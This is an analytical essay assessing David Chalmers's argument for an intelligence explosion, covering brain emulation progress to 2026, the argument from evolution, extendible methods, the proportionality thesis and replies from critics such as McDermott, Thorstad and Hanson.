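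The AI researcher Igor Aleksander thinks that designing a system more intelligent than humans requires complete self-knowledge and a complete cognitive psychology. Chalmers replies that brute-force copying could come first and theory later. This is mostly convincing, since someone can copy a recording of a symphony without knowing any harmony. Sandberg and Bostrom also think that engineers could manage without understanding the whole brain, but they say that emulation needs *some* functional understanding. The engineers must know which measurements matter, how each type of component behaves and how to tell whether the copy is working. That requires much less than complete self-knowledge, but still a large part of neuroscience.

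Aleksander also argued that the state of AI at the time showed that human-level AI was far off. Chalmers replied that this might cast doubt on forecasts that it would arrive within years or decades, but hardly on forecasts that it would arrive within centuries.

### Turing's program

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), Alan Turing described a small program he had written for the Manchester computer that answered any sixteen-digit number with another. He defied anyone to learn enough from its answers to predict its reply to a number they had not tried, and he doubted that even a thousand years of observation would be enough. Turing was defending the possibility of thinking machines, and he meant that our failure to find the laws behind human behaviour doesn't show that there are none. Later writers used his example to argue against brain modelling, reasoning that if observers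 can't work out the rules of a small program, they have little hope of working out those of a brain.

The argument counts against trying to reconstruct a mind from its behaviour alone. In *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025) give the example of a language model trained on someone's diary. It might imitate the writer's style very well, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary doesn't mention, it would probably invent one. The diary contains too little information about the brain's structure for anyone to reconstruct the brain from it. Brain emulation has an advantage here because researchers can examine the brain's parts directly.

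Part of Turing's difficulty remains even when researchers record the brain directly. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, passive recordings of neural activity often fit more than one model. To find out which is correct, researchers have to switch chosen neurons on or off and see how the others respond. They can do this in worms and flies, but no one will do it to every neuron of a living person.

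### Where brain emulation stands in 2026

Researchers use "emulation" in a slightly different sense from Chalmers. For Zanichelli and colleagues, an emulation reproduces a brain's outputs by implementing the same internal causes at some chosen level of detail. A model could meet their minimum standard for an emulation and still be quite inaccurate. A "human brain emulation" that met only this standard could talk nonsense, so building one wouldn't show that premise two was true.

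The worm C. elegans provides the least encouraging evidence. Researchers published the wiring of its roughly 300 neurons in 1986. Forty years later, models based on that wiring and attached to simulated bodies reproduce specific behaviours, but nobody has a validated emulation of the whole animal. This counts against simply assuming that steady progress in mapping brains will lead to emulating them. However, the effort has also been modest. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on brain emulation.

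Mapping has moved much faster with the fruit fly. In September 2026, Google Research's *A connectomics milestone* announced a complete map of the male fly's brain and central nervous system, made with the Janelia research campus and other collaborators. It is the largest brain map so far, but it records only the wiring and doesn't replicate any behaviour. In March 2026, the company Eon Systems had presented a simulated fly brain that controlled a simulated body. That comes closer to what Chalmers has in mind, because behaviour such as walking can be compared with the real animal's. But the simulation replicates only part of what a fly does, because it has no learning or memory, whereas a real fly can learn to avoid a smell that comes with an electric shock.

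Researchers have modelled parts of the mouse brain but have not emulated a mouse. In November 2025, the Allen Institute and Japan's University of Electro-Communications announced that they had simulated a whole mouse cortex, with nearly ten million neurons and 26 billion synapses, on the supercomputer Fugaku. They reproduced activity in a model cortex but did not reproduce an animal's behaviour. Researchers at Stanford University and elsewhere instead built a "digital twin" of the mouse's visual cortex by training a model on recordings from mice watching films. The model predicts how neurons will respond to new images. It is a simulation in Zanichelli and colleagues' sense, since it learns to match the neurons' responses without copying the wiring that causes them.

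A simulation can have as many neurons as a human brain without emulating one. Sandberg and Bostrom describe a 2005 simulation by Eugene Izhikevich with 10¹¹ neurons, as many as a human brain, and 10¹⁵ synapses. Simulating one second of activity took 50 days on a cluster of 27 processors. To save memory, the program generated the connections again each time it needed them instead of storing them, so the model could not have held the wiring of any actual brain.

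Getting the data is the harder problem. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that the capacity to record neural activity has grown about a hundredfold since 2008. Researchers can now follow nearly all the neurons of a larval zebrafish with calcium imaging, in which cells glow as they become active. But no method has yet captured individual spikes from more than 90 per cent of any animal's neurons at once. Data on both the structure and activity of the same individual's brain are very rare, and most models still leave out neuromodulation.

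Mapping has the best record of falling costs. Reconstructing a neuron cost an estimated $16,500 in the original worm project and costs about $100 in recent work on larval zebrafish. At $100 each, the roughly 100 billion neurons in a human brain would cost $10 trillion to reconstruct, and probably more, because mammalian neurons are larger and more complex. Reducing the total to $1 billion would require costs to fall another ten-thousandfold, which would take about seventy years at the average pace since the worm map.

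Human labour has been a large part of the cost. In a project that mapped a cubic millimetre of human cortex, experts spent more than three and a half hours per neuron correcting the software's mistakes. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, calculates that a whole human brain would take about 300 billion hours at that rate, or a year's work for about 150 million people. Better AI software is rapidly reducing the correction needed.

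### Is "within centuries" reasonable?

Sandberg's 2014 forecasting model gave even odds of whole brain emulation by 2064. Chalmers is more cautious, but thinks it more than likely that by 2100 people will be able to simulate individual cells, their connections and their plasticity very well. He allows another century for any remaining structure that matters to intelligent behaviour, and another century after that for the body and its surroundings. He calls these "seat-of-the-pants estimates".

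The third century looks generous. Sandberg and Bostrom estimate that simulating a body would take around 10¹⁴ operations a second and a convincing environment several times as many, which is a tiny fraction of what even the spiking model of the brain needs. The first century looks less generous. Today's simulated fly lacks plasticity, among other things, and a cheap map of a human brain would not supply it. Because researchers can't record or stimulate every neuron in a living person, they would have to infer how the cells behave from their structure and chemistry, and Zanichelli and colleagues say that inferring function from structure is an unsolved problem.

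Three centuries is still a long time for a problem that so few people have worked on, and premise two seems more likely true than false. The best reason for confidence would be a successful emulation of a small animal's brain. Zanichelli and colleagues recommend collecting wiring, activity and molecular data from the same individual worms, fish and flies, then finding out which details a faithful model needs. If a fly emulation learned and behaved normally with only a simple model of each synapse, the case for scale separation would be much stronger. If it kept failing even with all the chemistry included, centuries might not be enough to emulate a human brain.

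## What the argument adds to the case for an intelligence explosion

Suppose engineers emulate the woman's brain within a few centuries. Human-level AI then exists, and the equivalence premise is true. But this gives no reason to expect AI+, a machine more intelligent than every human, or the superintelligence that is supposed to follow. Chalmers defends the extension and amplification premises separately. He also gives another argument for the equivalence premise, based on evolution.

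### The argument from evolution

Evolution produced human-level intelligence without intelligence or foresight. Chalmers infers that people, who have both, should be able to produce it too, and much faster. He argues that if evolution did this mechanically and without miracles, we can produce human-level AI before long, and we will unless something prevents us.

The fact that intelligence evolved on Earth doesn't show how likely it was to evolve, because anyone who wonders about this must live on a planet where it did. Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence*, compare two possibilities. Intelligence might evolve on most planets that have life, or it might take so much luck that it evolves on only one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ of them. In either case, those who asked the question would find that intelligence had evolved on their own planet.

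How much this matters depends on what people should infer from their own existence, which philosophers dispute. According to the self-sampling assumption, you should reason as if you were chosen at random from all observers. Every evolved observer finds that intelligence evolved, so our evolution is no evidence that intelligence evolves easily. The self-indication assumption adds that your existence is evidence for hypotheses in which many observers exist. If intelligence evolves easily, vastly more planets have observers like us, so someone who began undecided should become almost certain that it does. Chalmers is fairly sympathetic to this assumption, which would rescue his argument. However, Shulman and Bostrom point out that the near-certainty would survive even very strong biological evidence against it, which some find objectionable.

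Other animals provide evidence that depends less on this dispute. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses, which lived at least 560 million years ago, was a tiny wormlike creature with a simple nervous system. Octopuses evolved memory and tool use separately from us. We could have existed without clever octopuses, so their intelligence is some evidence that parts of the process of evolving intelligence are easy. But octopuses and humans both inherited a nervous system, which may itself have taken extraordinary luck to evolve, and octopuses never reached human-level intelligence.

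Even if intelligence evolved easily, repeating the process on a computer might be impractical. Shulman and Bostrom estimate that simulating the neurons involved in a billion years of evolution within a single year would take between 10³¹ and 10⁴⁴ operations a second, which is at least ten billion times what the largest AI data centres of 2026 can do. Engineers could reduce the computation needed by selecting for intelligence alone, which evolution never did, but Shulman and Bostrom can't say whether the reduction would be a factor of 10⁵ or 10²⁵.

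Chalmers wrote in 2012 that he relied mainly on emulation, rather than on the argument from evolution, because of observer effects and the complexity of evolution. Emulation avoids both problems because human brains already exist. Even if they evolved only because our planet was very lucky, engineers could copy one without needing the same luck.

### Why emulation stops at human level

Chalmers's step from human-level AI to AI+ relies on extendible methods. A method of making intelligent systems is extendible if people can easily improve it to make more intelligent ones. If such a method produces the first human-level AI, its builders can soon extend it and make AI+. He thinks machine learning would probably be extendible, because programmers could improve the learning algorithm or let the system learn for longer. His contrasting example is having children, which reliably produces human-level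 intelligence, but which parents have no obvious way to improve so that their children are more intelligent.

Making a brain emulation more accurate increases its intelligence only until it matches the person being copied. An early emulation might lose track of a dinner plan halfway through, and engineers could correct such mistakes. They could also copy someone more intelligent, but even a perfect copy of the most intelligent human would only equal that person, whereas AI+ requires greater intelligence than any human has.

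The extension argument also has a gap unrelated to emulation. Chalmers says it follows from the definition of an extendible method that extending it will yield AI+. But human-level AI only has to match an average adult, and the most intelligent human is far above average. Builders might easily improve a method until it produced the equivalent of a good engineer, then be unable to improve it further. The premise therefore requires a method with considerable room for improvement.

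### From a copied brain to AI+

Chalmers thinks that emulation would still help people to find an extendible method, and he suggests several ways it might. The simplest is to run the emulation on faster hardware. An emulation that ran 1,000 times faster than the original brain could do 1,000 years of thinking in a year. Chalmers doesn't count speed as intelligence, so he wouldn't consider it more intelligent than the person it was copied from. If modelling spiking neurons were enough, running the emulation at that speed would take about 10²¹ operations a second, the whole capacity of one of today's largest AI data centres.

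A thousand years of thinking by a person of average ability might not produce a design for AI+, so the engineers would do better to emulate skilled AI researchers and make many copies of each. A hundred emulations running at a thousand times human speed could do 100,000 years of thinking every year. They would still have to wait for experiments in the outside world and for factories to make new chips, but much AI research happens on computers. If they succeeded, they would probably do it by inventing or improving a method other than emulation, such as a learning algorithm.

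In 2012 Chalmers went further and suggested that speed and numbers alone might produce something very close to superintelligence. He imagined a being that could do in one second what hundreds of geniuses on the Manhattan Project did in five years, which means thinking roughly 160 million times faster than they did. He thought such a being would be at least as far beyond us as we are beyond dogs. This fits awkwardly with a definition that excludes speed, though the definition would hardly matter to anyone living alongside such a being. Chalmers conceded that the boundary between speed and intelligence is hard to draw.

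Engineers could also modify an emulation to make it more intelligent, perhaps by adding neurons or changing how it stores memories. They could save a copy before each change and restore it if tests showed that the emulation had got worse, which nobody can do with a living brain. Brute-force copying was attractive because it required relatively little understanding of how the brain produces intelligence, but improving a brain requires more, since most random changes would probably damage it. Chalmers expects experiments on emulations to supply some of that understanding and to teach researchers about intelligence in general.

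These suggestions make it plausible that AI+ would follow emulation within decades. They don't show that anything more intelligent than a human is possible, and a critic could hold that humans are at or near the limit. Chalmers finds it unlikely that evolution stopped there. He is probably right, because human brains have to fit through a birth canal and run on about 20 watts, and an engineer would face neither restriction.

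### Ten per cent at a time

The amplification premise takes the argument from AI+ to superintelligence. Chalmers calls the first AI+ system AI₁ and its creator AI₀, and writes δ for the difference in their intelligence. AI₁ creates AI₂, AI₂ creates AI₃, and so on, with each system at least δ more intelligent than its creator. After enough generations, there will be superintelligence.

The case for an intelligence explosion depends on what Chalmers calls a proportionality thesis, the claim that increases in intelligence always bring proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems. Suppose AI₁ is 10 per cent more intelligent than its creator. If the thesis holds, each later generation can also be 10 per cent more intelligent than the one before. If returns diminish, the gains might be 10 per cent, 5 per cent, 2.5 per cent and so on. The table gives intelligence as a multiple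 of the starting level.

| Generations | Steady gains of 10% | Gains that halve each time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.10 | 1.10 |
| 2 | 1.21 | 1.16 |
| 5 | 1.61 | 1.21 |
| 10 | 2.59 | 1.21 |
| 49 | 107 | 1.21 |

With steady gains, intelligence passes a hundred times the starting level in the 49th generation. Chalmers uses that level as an example of a threshold for superintelligence. If each gain is half the last, intelligence never rises much more than 21 per cent above the starting level. Even with steady gains, reaching the threshold within thirty years would give each generation only about seven months to design and build the next. Chalmers expects faster hardware to speed up the process. But Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* argues that a period of ever-faster growth would probably end once the time between generations could shrink no further.

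McDermott (2012), in *Response to ‘The Singularity’ by David Chalmers*, objects that a series of ever-smaller increases will reach a limit. (The journal printed a faulty draft of the article, and Chalmers doesn't say which version he quotes.) Chalmers answers that his definitions already exclude such a series, because each increase must be at least δ. He is right, but that leaves open whether AI₁ can create an AI₂ that meets the definition. McDermott also objects that no method is extendible without limit. Chalmers replies that he needs extendibility only to get from human-level AI to AI+, and that more intelligent systems will invent new methods.

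The amplification premise depends on whether the proportionality thesis is true, and the evidence for it is thin. Chalmers's main example is Alan Turing, who was not enormously more able than the average person but could design a computer, while the average person could design nothing of importance. This shows that a small difference in ability can make a large difference to what someone designs. But Turing's computers were much less intelligent than Turing, so the example doesn't show that a more intelligent designer can keep producing designers more intelligent than itself.

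The philosopher David Thorstad makes a related criticism in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis*. According to one summary of the paper, he argues that Chalmers's evidence supports proportionality only at particular points, whereas an intelligence explosion requires it throughout. According to another, he cites evidence of diminishing returns in chess, Go and protein folding, where exponential increases in computing power have brought only linear gains in performance. If Thorstad means that proportionality must hold forever, he asks for too much, since Chalmers needs it only for the 49 or so generations that lead to superintelligence. But the record in chess and Go is a good reason to doubt that it would hold even that long.

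Chalmers recounts a parody of the whole argument by a teacher in one of his audiences. If we could train a superteacher, better at every kind of teaching than any existing teacher, it could train even better teachers, and a "teaching explosion" would follow. Nobody expects this, partly because a pupil's brain can absorb only so much. Designers of AI can change the brain as well as the lessons, so the parallel isn't exact, but it shows how heavily the argument depends on the proportionality thesis. Chalmers was disappointed that none of the commentators concentrated on the thesis, because he thought the prospects for a full intelligence explosion might depend largely on it.

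### Hanson, Dennett and Prinz

The economist Robin Hanson, one of the symposium's three mild sceptics, thought Chalmers's conclusion too weak to be interesting, because ordinary growth would eventually produce superintelligence anyway. Average IQ scores had been rising by about three points a decade, and culture had been adding to people's abilities for much longer. Chalmers replied that three points a decade comes to only 90 points in 300 years, which might reach AI+ but not superintelligence. Hanson's case relies on growth speeding up again, as it did with farming and industry. That is possible, but two earlier accelerations are weak evidence that a third will follow.

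Dennett's *The mystery of David Chalmers* (2012) is mostly about consciousness. According to Chalmers, Dennett's one concrete objection to the argument was that any measure of intelligence devised by humans would be too human-centred to be adequate. Chalmers answered that such a measure would still capture something people care about, so an explosion in it would matter.

The philosopher Jesse Prinz suggested that if an intelligence explosion is likely, it has probably happened already, and we are simulations created by superintelligent beings who will destroy us before we can threaten them. Chalmers replied that such beings would probably run millions of simulations without watching them, and could stop anything dangerous from escaping. Even if they did destroy humanity, that would be a defeater, which his conclusion allows for.

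### What machine learning changes

In 2010, Chalmers would have been surprised to see human-level AI before 2040. He thought the main obstacle was software, because nobody had come close to finding the right algorithms. He doubted that anyone would reach human-level AI by writing the whole program directly, but he didn't rule out machine learning. In *Are you a ‘PHILOSOPHICAL ZOMBIE’* (2026), an episode of Chris Hayes's podcast *Why Is This Happening?*, he said the current boom began in 2012, when Geoffrey Hinton and his students built a neural network that classified images better than any earlier system. Chalmers said that its basic design resembled ones researchers had used for some time, and that the big difference was computing power. Hardware had therefore held AI back more than he supposed in 2010.

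Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) argue in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence* that human-level AI has already arrived. They rely on three tiers of evidence, which Johnson describes in an article for the University of California. The lowest requires adequate conversation and basic literacy. The middle tier includes gold-medal performance in olympiads and PhD-level problem-solving in several fields, and the highest requires revolutionary scientific breakthroughs. In February 2026, they judged that the best language models had reached the lower two. Models have since produced major new results in mathematics, which strengthens the case that human-level AI is here.

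The blog post *Turing cycles* (2026) criticises Chen and colleagues for slipping from "general intelligence" to "artificial general intelligence", and calls the question itself a bad one. Chalmers's definition avoids this dispute over labels because it requires only that a system be as intelligent as an average adult, judged by behaviour. The best models are far better than the average adult at mathematics and programming. But Chalmers counts every physical output as behaviour, including cooking dinner as well as planning it, and a model that can prove theorems may be worse at cooking than the average adult. Whether AI has reached human level therefore depends on how the measure of intelligence weighs these abilities, which Chalmers leaves open. If it gives most weight to intellectual work, AI has passed human level, well before Chalmers expected.

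Chalmers told Hayes that AI systems are "not yet fully indistinguishable from human beings". He said judges had taken one model for the human 74 per cent of the time in five-minute conversations, but an expert with two hours would still notice differences. This doesn't settle whether the models are human-level in his sense, because an expert might identify a model by its knowing too much chemistry. Human-level AI has to be as intelligent as a human but, unlike an emulation, doesn't have to talk like a particular person.

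If today's models qualify as human-level AI, the equivalence premise is true and no longer needs the emulation argument. If they don't, the argument is still a reason to expect human-level AI that doesn't depend on further progress in machine learning. Machine learning also has an advantage over emulation for the next step, going beyond human-level AI, because Chalmers considered that kind of method likely to be extendible.

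Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, went much further in July 2026, saying in an interview reported by Fortune (2026), "We are now, like, in the singularity." An article from the University of Sydney (2026) replied that today's systems neither exceed human intelligence nor make themselves smarter. By Chalmers's definition, Altman's claim requires each generation of AI to create a more intelligent one, so doing well in examinations is not enough. Chalmers still supports the larger argument, writing on his web page *papers on AI and computation* that it "holds up pretty well".

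In Chalmers's argument, an AI that couldn't match people at everything could still start an intelligence explosion if it were good enough at building AI. In the 2010 paper he restates the argument without a general measure of intelligence, using a single capacity G, such as programming ability. G(x) is how much of the capacity a system x has, and G′(x) is the highest level of it that x can build into another system. The capacity amplifies itself, starting from us, if G′(us) is greater than G(us) and every increase in G brings at least a proportionate increase in G′. Other abilities will then explode too, if they rise with G.

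Researchers can directly test a model's ability to design AI by giving it part of their own work, such as inventing a better training method, and comparing its results with those of human experts. Poor results wouldn't refute the extension premise, because people can extend the AI themselves. The amplification premise, however, requires AI that can design its own successors, and the proportionality thesis requires the better designers among them to produce successors that are even better at design.
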